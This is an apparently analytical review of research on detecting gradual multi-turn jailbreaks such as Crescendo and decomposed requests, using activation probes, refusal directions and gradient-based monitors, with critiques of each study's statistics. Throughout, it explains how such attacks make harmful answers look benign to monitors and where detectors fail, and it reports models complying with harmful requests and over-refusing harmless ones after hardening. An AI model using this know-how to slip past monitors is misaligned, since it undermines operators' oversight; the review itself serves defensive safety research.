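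The two sets of tests used different tasks and judges, so 3.8% and 54.2% are only roughly comparable. In the Crescendo test, the judge model's verdicts did not always match the researchers' own definition of success. Some of the rates, such as 7.1% for one task, are impossible with 20 attempts, so the count must leave some out. Crescendo's success rate also varies with the set-up. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 34% against the same original model. The 64.2% and 54.2% figures come from one set-up, so comparing them avoids most of these problems, and the difference shows only a small benefit from circuit breakers.

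### One answer with different amounts of history

Because the automatic judge was unreliable, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran five Crescendo conversations by hand against the hardened model and checked that each ended in a harmful answer. They then fed the last k exchanges of each conversation, including the final answer, back into both models for different values of k. In the four-turn Winter War conversation, k = 1 means the last question and its answer, and k = 4 means the whole conversation. The final answer is the same each time, so any change in its activations comes from the text before it.

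For each model, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that labels each token harmful or harmless based on its activations. They trained it on replies from single exchanges, 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless. On single-turn examples held out from training, the probe was 99.7% accurate for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues applied the probes to the Crescendo answers, the share of tokens labelled harmful tended to fall as k rose, in both models. The sharpest fall usually came between k = 1 and k = 2, when one earlier exchange was added to the context. With the whole conversation in the context, the answers lay closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones. Only a conversation about firearms lacked the sharp early fall. The researchers suggest that the harmful training examples may not cover this subject, in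 which case the probe may not have recognised the answer as harmful even at k = 1.

The near-perfect accuracy on single exchanges probably overstates how good the probes were. The researchers appear to have split the data by token, so tokens from one reply could land in both the training set and the test set. Circuit-breaker training had also taught the hardened model to separate the same two collections of text. But Zou and colleagues tested a probe of almost the same design on attacks it had not seen. Across five single-turn tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, while the share of ordinary user requests that went unanswered rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. A probe like this can therefore handle unfamiliar single-turn attacks, which makes its trouble with Crescendo more informative.

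Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that because no message contains an explicitly harmful request, the model's activations stay in a region typical of harmless text and the model keeps answering. In their explanation, the model has all the context it needs to write the harmful answer by the last turn, and it still represents that answer as benign.

The sharp early fall suggests that much of the effect comes from how the latest exchanges frame the answer, and less from a slow build-up over many turns. The experiment also doesn't follow a conversation as it unfolds, because k counts backwards from the end. In the Winter War example, k = 2 means turns three and four without the first two, a context the model never had during the conversation. A probe that read every turn as it arrived might show a different pattern.

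### Which part of the history matters

The researchers ran three further tests, each time reading the activations of the same final answer.

In one test, they replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the harmful content. The probes then labelled a substantially larger share of tokens as harmful in every case. They can recognise these answers as harmful when the request before them is explicit, so the answers were not simply too mild to detect.

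In another test, they put the whole conversation before the final answer into a single user message, so the model's earlier answers were no longer marked as its own. The results were almost identical to those for the normal conversation. The two models treated the text much the same whether it was marked as their own or as the user's, so there was no sign that they trusted their own text more. The markers between turns were also absent in this test, so they are unlikely to be why the probes failed.

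The third test kept the user's messages but masked the model's earlier answers so that they couldn't influence the final one. In some conversations, including one about drug synthesis, the share labelled harmful rose, so the earlier answers had been making the final one look more benign. In others it barely changed, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible for making the final answer look benign. The results were mixed and covered five conversations, so we can't say whether the earlier answers or the user's messages matter more in general.

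None of the tests put unrelated harmless conversation before the same answer. That control would show how much of the fall comes from length alone. The probes were trained on single exchanges, so they could behave differently on any text late in a long context. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, provides indirect evidence against length as the main cause. In its experiments, an attack's success depended more on how deliberately its intent was organised across turns than on matched increases in context length. But that result concerns whether attacks succeed, and length could still affect the probes' scores.

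### A failed transfer or missing information?

The result shows that a probe trained on single exchanges does not transfer well to these conversations. Concluding that the model has lost track of the harm would require more evidence.

Suppose activation vectors had only two entries, and that in single exchanges, harmful texts lie at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 0). A probe trained on these texts would flag any text whose first entry is above 0.5. Now suppose that in long conversations, harmful texts lie at (0, 1) and harmless ones still at (0, 0). The probe would miss every harmful conversation, although a probe using the second entry would catch them all. The first probe would give the same scores if harmful and harmless conversations both lay at (0, 0), where no probe could separate them.

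Of the three conditions for detecting cumulative intent, one was met, because the evidence was in the context, and one was not, because the probes had not been trained on conversations of several turns. We can therefore infer little from their failure about the remaining condition, whether the model had combined the evidence into a representation of purpose. If the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues holds for these models, the last vector identifies the whole conversation, so the information cannot have been lost entirely. It is still uncertain whether the model represents the harm in a form that a simple probe can read.

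Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that it is hard to know how far their probes capture the model's own representation of harmfulness rather than some other difference between the training texts and the Crescendo conversations. They have much better evidence for their narrower, practical conclusion that defences developed on single turns leave a gap multi-turn attacks can exploit.

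The study also tested the probes on harmful multi-turn conversations but not on harmless ones, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate or AUROC that an operator would need. Suppose a probe labelled 10% of the tokens harmful in Crescendo answers and 1% in the final answers of equally long harmless conversations. The 10% would look like a failure beside the near-perfect accuracy on single exchanges, but an operator could still separate the two groups by setting a threshold between 1% and 10%. The probe that Zou and colleagues tested stops an answer as soon as one token scores above its threshold, so a small share of suspicious tokens might be enough to stop a harmful answer.

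The most direct test of whether a readable signal exists would be to train a probe on multi-turn conversations. *NeuroFilter* (2026) reports that probes for single prompts do not directly generalise to such conversations, and it builds a detector around the change between turns instead. Lu and colleagues retrained the model itself, using material from multi-turn attacks in several defences, including circuit breakers. The retrained circuit breakers lowered Crescendo's success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 34% to 10%, and that of ActorAttack, another multi-turn method, from 58.5% to 16.5%.

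The retrained model also refused many more harmless requests, with wrongful refusals rising from 13.7% to 52.0% on one test set. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a blurred boundary inside the model, where harmless questions on sensitive subjects lie close to harmful ones. Their method adds a training term that pushes the two groups apart. It gave the same protection against both attacks with a wrongful refusal rate of 28.7%, about twice the original rate.

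These results show that a model of this size can learn to resist most Crescendo attacks. They don't show that the original model already had a usable signal, because the training changed its activations. They also don't show how much the multi-turn material contributed, because the main comparison doesn't include a model trained the same way on only single requests. The retrained model may have learned to recognise harmful answers without recognising the purpose of the questions that led to them.

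The same distinction limits what we can conclude about cumulative intent from Bullwinkel and colleagues' result. Their probes read the final answer after the model has written it, and their training labels describe the content of single exchanges. The experiment therefore tests whether a harmful answer still looks harmful after a gradual build-up, not whether the activations on the user's last message, before any answer exists, reflect where the conversation has been heading. A decomposition attack may never produce a harmful answer for such probes to detect.

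### The refusal signal over three turns

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, tracked how far Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations lay along the refusal direction during multi-turn attacks that their own system generated. Earlier researchers had linked this direction in activation space to refusals. Suppressing this direction stops a model from refusing, and activations further along it indicate a stronger refusal signal.

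| Input | Refusal signal in the final layer |
|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | −0.0081 |

About 94% of the fall had already happened by the first turn, although the paper describes it as a steady drift away from refusal. The opening message was also different from the direct request, so most of the fall comes from the difference between two prompts rather than from a growing conversation. The paper doesn't report how many conversations these values come from or how much the values varied, so the small changes from turn 1 to turn 3 may not be reliable.

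Li and colleagues also compared their system with other attacks. The strongest conversations from ActorAttack and from X-Teaming, in which several language models plan the attack together, kept a substantially positive refusal signal. Yet on one standard set of harmful requests, these methods succeeded against the same model 79.0% and 85.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for Li and colleagues' system. A model can evidently comply while much of its refusal signal remains, so a monitor might still have a signal to detect in attacks like these.

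A low refusal signal would be a poor indicator of misuse on its own. Li and colleagues point out that harmless multi-turn conversations, such as technical discussions and creative writing, also have low values. A model may also represent refusal and harm separately, so losing the refusal signal doesn't establish that the harm signal is gone.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the final question fixed and shuffled the earlier parts of the conversation. The model complied substantially less often, although the content was the same. Information about the order of the conversation therefore affects how the model processes the final question. This does not show that the model represents the user's purpose, since shuffling the scenes of a story also changes how it reads.

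### Other signals, attacks and models

The closest thing to a partial replication is *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026), which uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient describes how each of a model's parameters would need to change to make a given output more likely. The paper uses a method called GradSafe, which calculates the gradient for a reply that begins with "Sure" and measures how closely it resembles the average gradient for a set of unsafe prompts. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues applied GradSafe to conversations by scoring the user's messages in groups and keeping the highest score.

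They compared two kinds of attack with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. The first set had 537 attacks written by people, and the second had 149 successful Crescendo attacks against Llama 3.1 8B, with about three user messages each. The table gives the AUROC for different numbers of user messages scored together.

| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
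|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector performed at chance on single Crescendo messages and well below chance on groups of them, where it ranked the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. Sheta and colleagues attribute this partly to the attacks' neutral, formal wording and partly to harmless early messages that dilute the signal. The comparison set also contributed, because some of its WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates and other adversarial-looking text. The researchers deliberately kept these conversations because a real service would receive them too.

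This agrees with Bullwinkel and colleagues that context can make an attack look more benign to a detector built on single prompts, but the two detectors were given different text. GradSafe received only the user's messages, whereas the harmful content in Crescendo mostly appears in the model's answers. Llama Guard, a text classifier, did even worse on the same user messages alone, with an AUROC between 0.14 and 0.19. The missing answers therefore explain at least part of GradSafe's weak result, which is not specific to signals from inside the model.

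Sheta and colleagues also tried to fix the failed transfer by building the reference gradient from multi-turn attacks. In a pilot with 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the original reference. A test this small can't rule out a benefit, but the result gives no sign that a better reference alone would solve the problem.

The choice of harmless conversations made a larger difference. With three messages scored together, the AUROC for human-written attacks was 0.98 against harmless conversations generated by a language model and 0.76 against real ones from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the generated conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Any follow-up to Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment would need to compare the attacks with real harmless conversations, preferably of the same length.

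It would also need more attacks and more models. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) takes its conversations from Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, with 20 attempts per goal, while Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only Crescendo. The measurements from Bullwinkel, Li, Sheta and their colleagues all come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Results differ even between models of this size. On Llama, adding more messages made GradSafe worse at detecting human-written attacks, while on Qwen it performed near chance throughout and did best with all the messages together. A larger model might keep track of the harm through a long conversation, or the framing might influence it just as much, and we can't tell which from experiments on these small models.

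## Can a probe that follows the change from turn to turn detect hidden intent?

The probes that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested on Crescendo answers were trained on single exchanges, so they may have missed a signal that appears only in longer conversations. In *NeuroFilter*, Saswat Das and Ferdinando Fioretto (2026) trained probes on multi-turn conversations, using the activations at the user's latest message, before the model answered. These probes detected every held-out attempt to draw out private information gradually, usually within three turns. On decomposed requests, they were about 90% accurate at best.

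These results are the main evidence that activations carry a usable signal of hidden intent. However, the privacy tests were small, and the probes may have relied partly on the subject or style of the messages.

### Velocity and drift

Das and Fioretto take the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of each user message. If a(p₁…pₜ) is the activation vector after the first t messages, the activation velocity at turn t is

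vₜ = a(p₁…pₜ) − a(p₁…pₜ₋₁).

The velocity is the change that the latest message made. A message might leave the activations in a region that looks harmless and still move them in a suspicious direction, and a manipulative user might keep pushing the same way. To detect this, Das and Fioretto train a linear probe on velocities from attacks and from harmless conversations. The probe's weights, w, give each change a score, and the sum of the scores is the cumulative drift:

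Cₜ = v₁·w + v₂·w + … + vₜ·w.

The detector flags the conversation when Cₜ rises above a threshold.

This sum is simpler than it looks. With aₜ as shorthand for a(p₁…pₜ), and a₀ for the activations before the first message,

Cₜ = (a₁ − a₀)·w + (a₂ − a₁)·w + … + (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)·w = (aₜ − a₀)·w.

Every intermediate vector appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving only the start and the current state. In the following example, each conversation has four values of a·w, one at the start and one after each of three messages.

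| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 − 2 + 3 = 4 |
| Conversation B | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | −1 + 8 − 3 = 4 |

Both conversations have a drift of 4 after the third message, although they took different paths. Das and Fioretto acknowledge that the drift does not keep the full path. They also write that a consistently rising drift indicates systematic steering, but a threshold on the drift can't distinguish a steady rise from a single jump.

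The path can still affect whether the detector raises an alarm, because it checks the drift after every message. Conversation A has drifts of 3, 1 and 4, while B has −1, 7 and 4. A threshold of 5 would flag B at the second turn and never flag A.

The drift is therefore an ordinary linear probe's score on the latest message minus the same probe's score on the starting point. If every conversation starts from the same context, the subtraction lowers all scores equally, and adjusting the threshold would have the same effect. If the contexts differ, for instance because the assistant holds a different person's records each time, the subtraction might remove some irrelevant variation.

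Adding up the changes also doesn't accumulate evidence the way Bayes' rule does. If the model's activations at turn seven no longer reflect a revealing question from turn two, the drift at turn seven won't reflect it either, so the probe depends on the model to accumulate evidence across turns.

### What training on the changes might add

Training on the changes between turns could still produce better weights. A probe trained on the total displacement, aₜ − a₀, may learn where one type of attack tends to end up, whereas a probe trained on velocities has to find a direction in which individual messages shift the activations, and different types of attack might share that direction.

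If all conversations had the same length, a simple difference of averages, like Llorente-Saguer's harm direction, would point the same way whether it was computed from turn-to-turn changes or from the displacement over the whole conversation. The average change over T turns is (a_T − a₀)/T, which is the whole displacement divided by T. Das and Fioretto use logistic regression, which also accounts for how much the examples vary around their averages, so the two kinds of training can produce different weights.

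In an appendix, Das and Fioretto compare the velocity and displacement probes on Qwen 2.5 32B. They trained both probes on the same type of privacy attack. On held-out conversations of that type, the velocity probe had one false positive and the displacement probe made no errors. On Crescendo attacks, which were not in either probe's training data, the velocity probe caught every attack and the displacement probe missed two. This would be expected if the velocity probe had learned a more general direction, but the probes' results differ on only three conversations, and they call the findings preliminary.

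The displacement probe did nearly as well as the velocity probe. This suggests that most of the improvement over single-prompt probes comes from training on multi-turn conversations, whether or not the probe receives them as a series of changes.

### Conversations that seek private information

In the main privacy test, an assistant has a patient's records and talks to an insurance agent. Its instructions allow it to share some of the contents, such as the policy details and the most recent hospital visit, but not the rest of the medical history. In the attacks, which GPT-4o mini generated, the supposed agent tries to extract the forbidden details over 20 turns. A conversation counts as an attack if the user intends to extract those details, even if the assistant reveals nothing.

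Das and Fioretto generated 80 conversations, some attacks and some harmless, and held out half for testing. They tested the probe on GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. On each model, it flagged every held-out attack of this type within the first three turns. The share of harmless conversations it flagged peaked at 10%, on GPT-OSS at the second turn. Across ten further random splits of the conversations, on GPT-OSS and Qwen, the probes detected all attacks within two to four turns, and their accuracy exceeded 95% at every turn after the first.

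Luck can strongly affect results on a test set of 40 conversations. If half were attacks, a detector that missed 14% of attacks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 20. Repeating the split makes the result less likely to depend on one lucky division, but every split draws on the same 80 conversations. The false-positive rate is even less certain. The paper lists it as 0.05% for Qwen, which is impossible with so few harmless conversations, since one false alarm among 20 would be 5%. The figure was probably meant as a proportion, 0.05, which is one conversation in 20.

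The speed of detection is also a problem, because if a probe is more than 95% accurate by the second message, the attacks must differ from the harmless conversations before most of the gradual steering has taken place. The subject of the questions may explain much of this difference. In an experiment with single prompts, Das and Fioretto trained a separate probe to recognise questions about each forbidden item, then combined these probes into one that identified privacy attacks with up to 98% accuracy. They conclude that the direction for a privacy violation comes largely from the directions for the sensitive items.

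That is acceptable in a privacy filter, because asking for a forbidden item is the violation. But it makes the privacy test weaker evidence that a probe can recognise a purpose spread across individually harmless messages.

Another weakness of the single-prompt experiments is that the same prompt could appear in both training and testing, though never with the same records. The 16,000 cases for the insurance scenario come from only 80 prompts, 40 malicious and 40 benign, each paired with 200 sets of records. A probe could therefore score well by recognising wording from training, which may help explain the accuracies of nearly 100% at most layers.

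### New attackers and the choice of threshold

Das and Fioretto also tested the trained probes against live attackers that used other methods, including Crescendo and GOAT, an automated attacker that plans and adapts its messages during the conversation. GPT-4o mini ran these attacks, which targeted the same private details as before.

The results depended on the threshold. With a threshold chosen by cross-validation on the original attacks, the probes flagged the new attacks less often and later, and on GPT-OSS they took up to seven turns to detect them all. The only harmless conversations flagged at this threshold were the few already mentioned on GPT-OSS. With the threshold at zero, which flags any net movement in the attack direction, the probes caught every Crescendo and GOAT attack within five turns, but one harmless conversation on GPT-OSS stayed flagged for the first eight to ten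 turns, up from six.

Das and Fioretto recommend zero as the more general setting. They based this on comparing results on the test conversations, so testing on new conversations would give a fairer estimate of how well it works.

The success against Crescendo need not conflict with the result that Crescendo answers look increasingly benign inside the model, because the two experiments probed for different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for general harmfulness in the model's final answer, whereas Das and Fioretto looked for a user's interest in a known list of private details. The attack methods were new to Das and Fioretto's probes, but the details under attack were the same. Their result therefore shows some transfer between styles of attack, but they did not test whether the probes could detect a Crescendo conversation about a different harm.

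### Comparisons with text-based defences

Llama Guard 4 missed 65% of the multi-turn privacy attacks and flagged every harmless conversation, even though Das and Fioretto had given it the privacy rule. The probes did far better. But reversing Llama Guard's verdicts would catch 65% of the attacks with no false positives, so the attacks and harmless conversations in the test must have differed in ways that were visible in the text. One possible reason is that an honest insurance agent asks for medical details openly, while an attacker asks indirectly.

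The other text-based defence, a set of language-model firewalls, missed only 2.5% of the attacks. The firewalls' rules came from logs of earlier conversations in the same scenario. The firewalls also removed all the patient data that the assistant needed for its legitimate task, so the share of harmless conversations that achieved their purpose fell from 100% to zero. Because this failure came from withholding too much data, it is weak evidence about whether text can reveal an attacker's intent.

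Das and Fioretto did not train a text classifier on the conversations they used to train the probes, so we can't tell whether the activations provided any information beyond what such a classifier would get from the text.

Using a probe instead of Llama Guard would save an operator time overall if nearly all conversations were harmless. On Qwen 2.5 32B, a probe added about 0.06 milliseconds to a normal exchange, compared with 379 milliseconds for Llama Guard. Stopping an attack took slightly longer with the probe, 632 milliseconds against 549, because Qwen has to process the message before the probe can score it.

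### Decomposed requests

The second dataset is closer to the problem of cumulative intent. *FRACTURED-SORRY-Bench* (Priyanshu and Vijay, 2024) split each of 450 unsafe requests, covering 45 topics, into four to seven sub-questions that looked innocent individually, and put these to a model one after another. GPT-4 judged whether the combined answers served the original request. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 11.6% for direct requests to 49.6% for decomposed ones. The rate for decomposed requests was also near 50% on the three other models.

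Das and Fioretto used 450 of these decomposed conversations and 450 benign ones, 60% for training and 40% for testing. They tested six models, including the recent Muse Glimmer 30B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.8 27B. After three turns, the probes were more than 80% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. At their best turn, they exceeded 90% on all six models. In cross-validation, accuracy averaged over the turns was 87.1% for GPT-OSS, 86.8% for Qwen 2.5 and 88.8% for Llama 3.3.

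These numbers are more reliable than those for the privacy conversations, because in a test of this size chance could move an accuracy of 90% by only three or four percentage points. The probes also needed little training data. On GPT-OSS, training on 150 conversations instead of 250 lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points at all but two turns.

The difficulty is that the attacks often lost their purpose when the questions were split up. Priyanshu and Vijay report that 49.3% of the sets still conveyed the original harmful intent, 27.1% conveyed it in part and 23.6% had lost it. A perfect reader of intent would judge the last group harmless, while the test counts them as attacks. Even if that reader recognised every partial case as harmful, its accuracy on 450 attacks and 450 benign conversations would be only

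(344 + 450) / 900 = 88.2%.

An accuracy above 90% therefore suggests that the probes also used something other than intent. This is not proof, because the gap is small and the intent labels may contain errors. But the averages of 87% to 89% also suggest this, because they include the early turns, when even a perfect reader would have seen only one or two innocent-looking questions.

Subject matter could distinguish the attacks from the benign conversations. Questions derived from requests about hate speech or crime may keep returning to sensitive subjects, even when each question is acceptable. Style could also distinguish them, because one prompting method produced all the attacks. Das and Fioretto don't explain where the 450 benign conversations came from or whether they matched the attacks in subject and style, but they did produce benign versions of their single privacy prompts in the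 same style as the attacks.

A good test would pair each attack with a harmless conversation that matches it in subject, style and length. For example, an attack that asks about the chemistry of cleaning products for a bad purpose could be paired with a conversation that asks about the same products in order to store them safely. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) partly does this for a detector that reads text. Its dataset has 98,626 conversations, about 110 times as many as the decomposition test. The 50,287 safe ones combine real dialogues with hard negatives, which are harmless examples written to resemble attacks. The dataset also covers eight attack strategies, including conversations that begin on a benign subject and turn harmful over 6 to 34 turns.

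Even with better matching, the results would not show whether the model had combined the questions. The probes became more accurate as the conversations went on, but that could be because each new question was another chance for a revealing word or subject to appear. Comparing the probe with Garg's floor, the best score from judging each question separately, would help show which explanation is right, but *NeuroFilter* does not include that comparison.

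The system prompt may also have affected the results. In the decomposition test, it told the model that users might split up harmful requests and that it had to recognise the intent and refuse. This could have prompted the model to work out the purpose of the questions, which would strengthen a real signal of cumulative intent. An operator could give the same instruction, but the results may not hold for a model without it. For single privacy prompts, the probes did not need such an instruction. Das and Fioretto ran the PrivacyLens benchmark without safety instructions, and probes at some layers were perfectly accurate.

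### One probe for each kind of harm

A general harm probe would be convenient because an operator could train it once and use it on every conversation. Das and Fioretto trained one on 2,000 attacks and 2,000 benign prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of general jailbreaks, and applied it to the single-prompt version of the insurance scenario on GPT-OSS. Its accuracy was close to chance at several layers and never exceeded 65%. This is unsurprising, because a patient's medical history is not harmful in itself, and the question is improper only because of the rule about who may know that history.

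Even two privacy tasks seemed to have little in common. In a second scenario, the assistant arranges a meeting and is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not what else is in the calendar. Das and Fioretto compared the probe's direction for this task with the one for insurance on Qwen 2.5 32B. The average cosine between them was zero, so moving along one direction would not change the score on the other.

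They take this as evidence that privacy violations have no single direction inside the model. The conclusion is plausible, but the cosine alone is weak support for it, because two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles. Two probes can also rely on different details of their training prompts and miss a feature the tasks share. A more informative test would apply the insurance probe to the scheduling conversations and measure its accuracy there.

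If each kind of harm needs its own probe, an operator has to know in advance which harms to look for. That is feasible for an assistant with one job and a written privacy rule. A general chat service would need probes for many harms, and a decomposition attack aimed at a harm not on the list could go undetected. Das and Fioretto suggest running several probes side by side and stopping a conversation if any of them flags it. Each added probe would also add false positives.

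The probes are also specific to one model. When Das and Fioretto trained single-prompt probes on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them to the instruction-tuned version, accuracy fell at most layers. They advise retraining after any fine-tuning, which takes little work if labelled conversations are available. Changing the numerical precision of Qwen 2.5 32B made little difference.

### What 90% accuracy means when misuse is rare

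Half of the conversations in the decomposition test were attacks. If only 100 conversations in a million were attacks, a probe that correctly classified 90% of attacks and 90% of harmless conversations would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Accuracy also doesn't show how errors divide between attacks and harmless conversations. On a test with equal numbers of each, a probe would be 90% accurate if it caught 80% of attacks with no false positives, or if it caught every attack but flagged 20% of harmless conversations. The first probe could be very useful to an operator, but the second would be unusable for automatic blocking. Das and Fioretto report accuracy for decomposed requests, rather than the share of attacks caught at a low false-positive rate.

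If a probe catches 90% of attacks and 100 in every million conversations are attacks, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 30,000 benign conversations, even if none of them triggered an alarm. The decomposition test held out 40% of its benign conversations, or 180. Even if none of those triggered an alarm, the true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.7%.

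Checking after every message makes the requirement stricter. The detector has 20 chances to wrongly flag a harmless 20-turn conversation, though these chances are not independent because the scores are related. The false-positive rate that matters to an operator is the share of harmless conversations flagged at any point, which can be much higher than the share flagged at a given turn.

More errors are acceptable in some uses. An assistant that handles confidential records may attract far more attackers than a public chat service. If one conversation in 100 were an attack, about one in 12 alarms from the same 90% probe would point to a real attack. A false alarm also does less harm if it leads only to a second check. Das and Fioretto suggest that a language model could review the flagged conversations.

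### Other signals that develop over time

*TrajGuard* (2026) also follows movement through activation space, but within a single answer. At the end of the prompt, the activations for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for benign requests. As the model wrote its answer, the jailbreak activations moved towards a harmful region, sooner in some models than in others. For attacks like these, waiting for part of the answer gives a detector more information than the prompt alone. The method is less useful against a decomposition attack in which every answer is acceptable.

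A study of persuasion, a harmless subject, gives better evidence that a probe can follow a property from turn to turn. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on activations from Llama-3.2-3B to tell whether one speaker in a dialogue had persuaded the other, using about 100 synthetic dialogues for each outcome. They then applied the probes after every turn, with the conversation up to that point in the context.

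On synthetic dialogues between language models, the AUROC reached 1 at the second-to-last turn, around the point where persuasion usually happened. The harder test used conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. These averaged 20 turns and included small talk and goodbyes, which the training dialogues lacked. Here the AUROC peaked in the middle of the conversation, again where persuasion tended to occur. Persuasion succeeded in most of the original conversations, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write additional unsuccessful ones. Some of the measured difference between successful and unsuccessful conversations may therefore reflect the difference between human and machine writing.

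These probes had an easier task than a probe for hidden intent. People usually show whether an argument has convinced them, whereas someone who splits up a harmful request tries to hide its purpose. Reading the text also worked well for persuasion. When Jaipersaud and colleagues asked the same Llama model whether persuasion had occurred, its performance peaked at almost the same turn and level as the probe's, so the probe's main benefit here was speed.

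One of the probe's errors is relevant to misuse. In a conversation where the person refused to donate, the probe's estimate of persuasion correctly fell sharply at the refusal. It then rose over the last two turns, when the speakers wished each other a nice day. The probe had classified friendliness as agreement and given the latest messages more weight than the clearer evidence before them.

A drift score could make the same kind of error, because it depends only on the current state and the starting state. A few ordinary messages at the end of a suspicious conversation might bring it back below the threshold. An operator could prevent this by keeping the highest score so far, but then any false alarm would also last for the rest of the conversation.

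## Do harm probes read harm, wording or the model's plan to refuse?

When someone asks a chat model outright for something dangerous, the request is harmful, the wording is alarming and the model is about to refuse. A probe trained on such requests could learn to detect any of the three, and it would correctly classify similar requests whichever it learned.

Probes that detect harm, wording or the model's plan to refuse should perform differently on misuse spread over many messages. The pieces of a decomposed task have innocuous wording, so a probe that detects wording has little to detect. When a gradually escalating conversation succeeds, the model complies, so a probe that detects the plan to refuse loses its signal just when an operator needs it. Only a probe that detects the harm itself could be expected to work on both kinds of misuse.

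### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat software puts each message into a template, whose fixed tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token, just before the reply. At both positions, the model has processed the whole request.

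One study examined requests that three small models handled wrongly, either by answering harmful ones or by refusing harmless ones. At the last instruction token, the activations for these requests grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused.

Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens to lower the refusal rate, so that they could find enough harmful requests that the models answered. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this step on 18 models, the replies mostly became incoherent, so many of the requests counted as answered had not really been answered.

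A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues avoids that problem. They gave the model harmless instructions, such as one about how to "kill the lights", and asked it to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harm direction to the activations tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Both directions can make a model refuse ordinary requests, but their different effects here are good evidence that they represent different things.

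If a model still represents harm when it complies, a monitor could use that. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, which computes

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)].

Here h is the activation vector at the last instruction token, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Latent Guard flags a prompt if the score is positive, meaning that h is more like the harmful average than the harmless one.

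Latent Guard recognised 42% to 75% of the harmful prompts that had persuaded a model to comply, depending on the model, while the text classifier Llama Guard 3 recognised at most 18%. The harm scores also hardly changed after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful instructions. Both results are consistent with a harm signal that persists when the model complies.

However, persuasion sometimes moved the harm score itself to the harmless side. Latent Guard also did badly on unfamiliar data. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the versions built on Llama 3 and Qwen2 caught only 20% to 53% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples of the relevant harm raised this to between 83% and 96%. An operator would apparently need examples of each kind of harm, as with the privacy probes of Das and Fioretto.

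### Telling a judgment from a plan

Mishra and colleagues describe any harm score as a mixture:

s = aJ + bP + ε.

J is a judgment of the request, based on features such as its topic and what it asks for. P reflects the model's plan to refuse and rises with its probability of refusing, and ε is everything else. A score dominated by P can do well on a benchmark, because models refuse most plainly harmful requests, but it can't catch a request that the model is entirely willing to answer.

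We can't calculate from the probe's score alone how much it reflects the model's judgment of harm (a) and how much it reflects the plan to refuse (b), because both depend on the same request. Mishra and colleagues therefore compared models that responded differently to the same prompt. If one model refuses a prompt that another answers, their plans differ, but they could still have judged the prompt the same way.

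For each pair of models, they took the prompts that exactly one of the two refused. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's scores separate the prompts A refused from those it answered, and π_BA the same for B. The test statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

Suppose four such prompts get the same score in both models.

| Prompt | Refused by | Score in both models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 |
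| 3 | B | 0.6 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 |

The prompts A refused score higher than the ones it answered in three of the four possible pairs, so π_AB is 0.75. The prompts B refused score higher in only one of the four pairs, so π_BA is 0.25 and Π is 0. Any score that is the same in both models gives a Π of 0, however well it detects harm. If each model gave its highest scores to the prompts it refused itself, Π would be 1. Even using the model's own probability of beginning its reply with a refusal as the score gave a Π of only 0.45 to 0.49, partly because the refusal labels contain errors.

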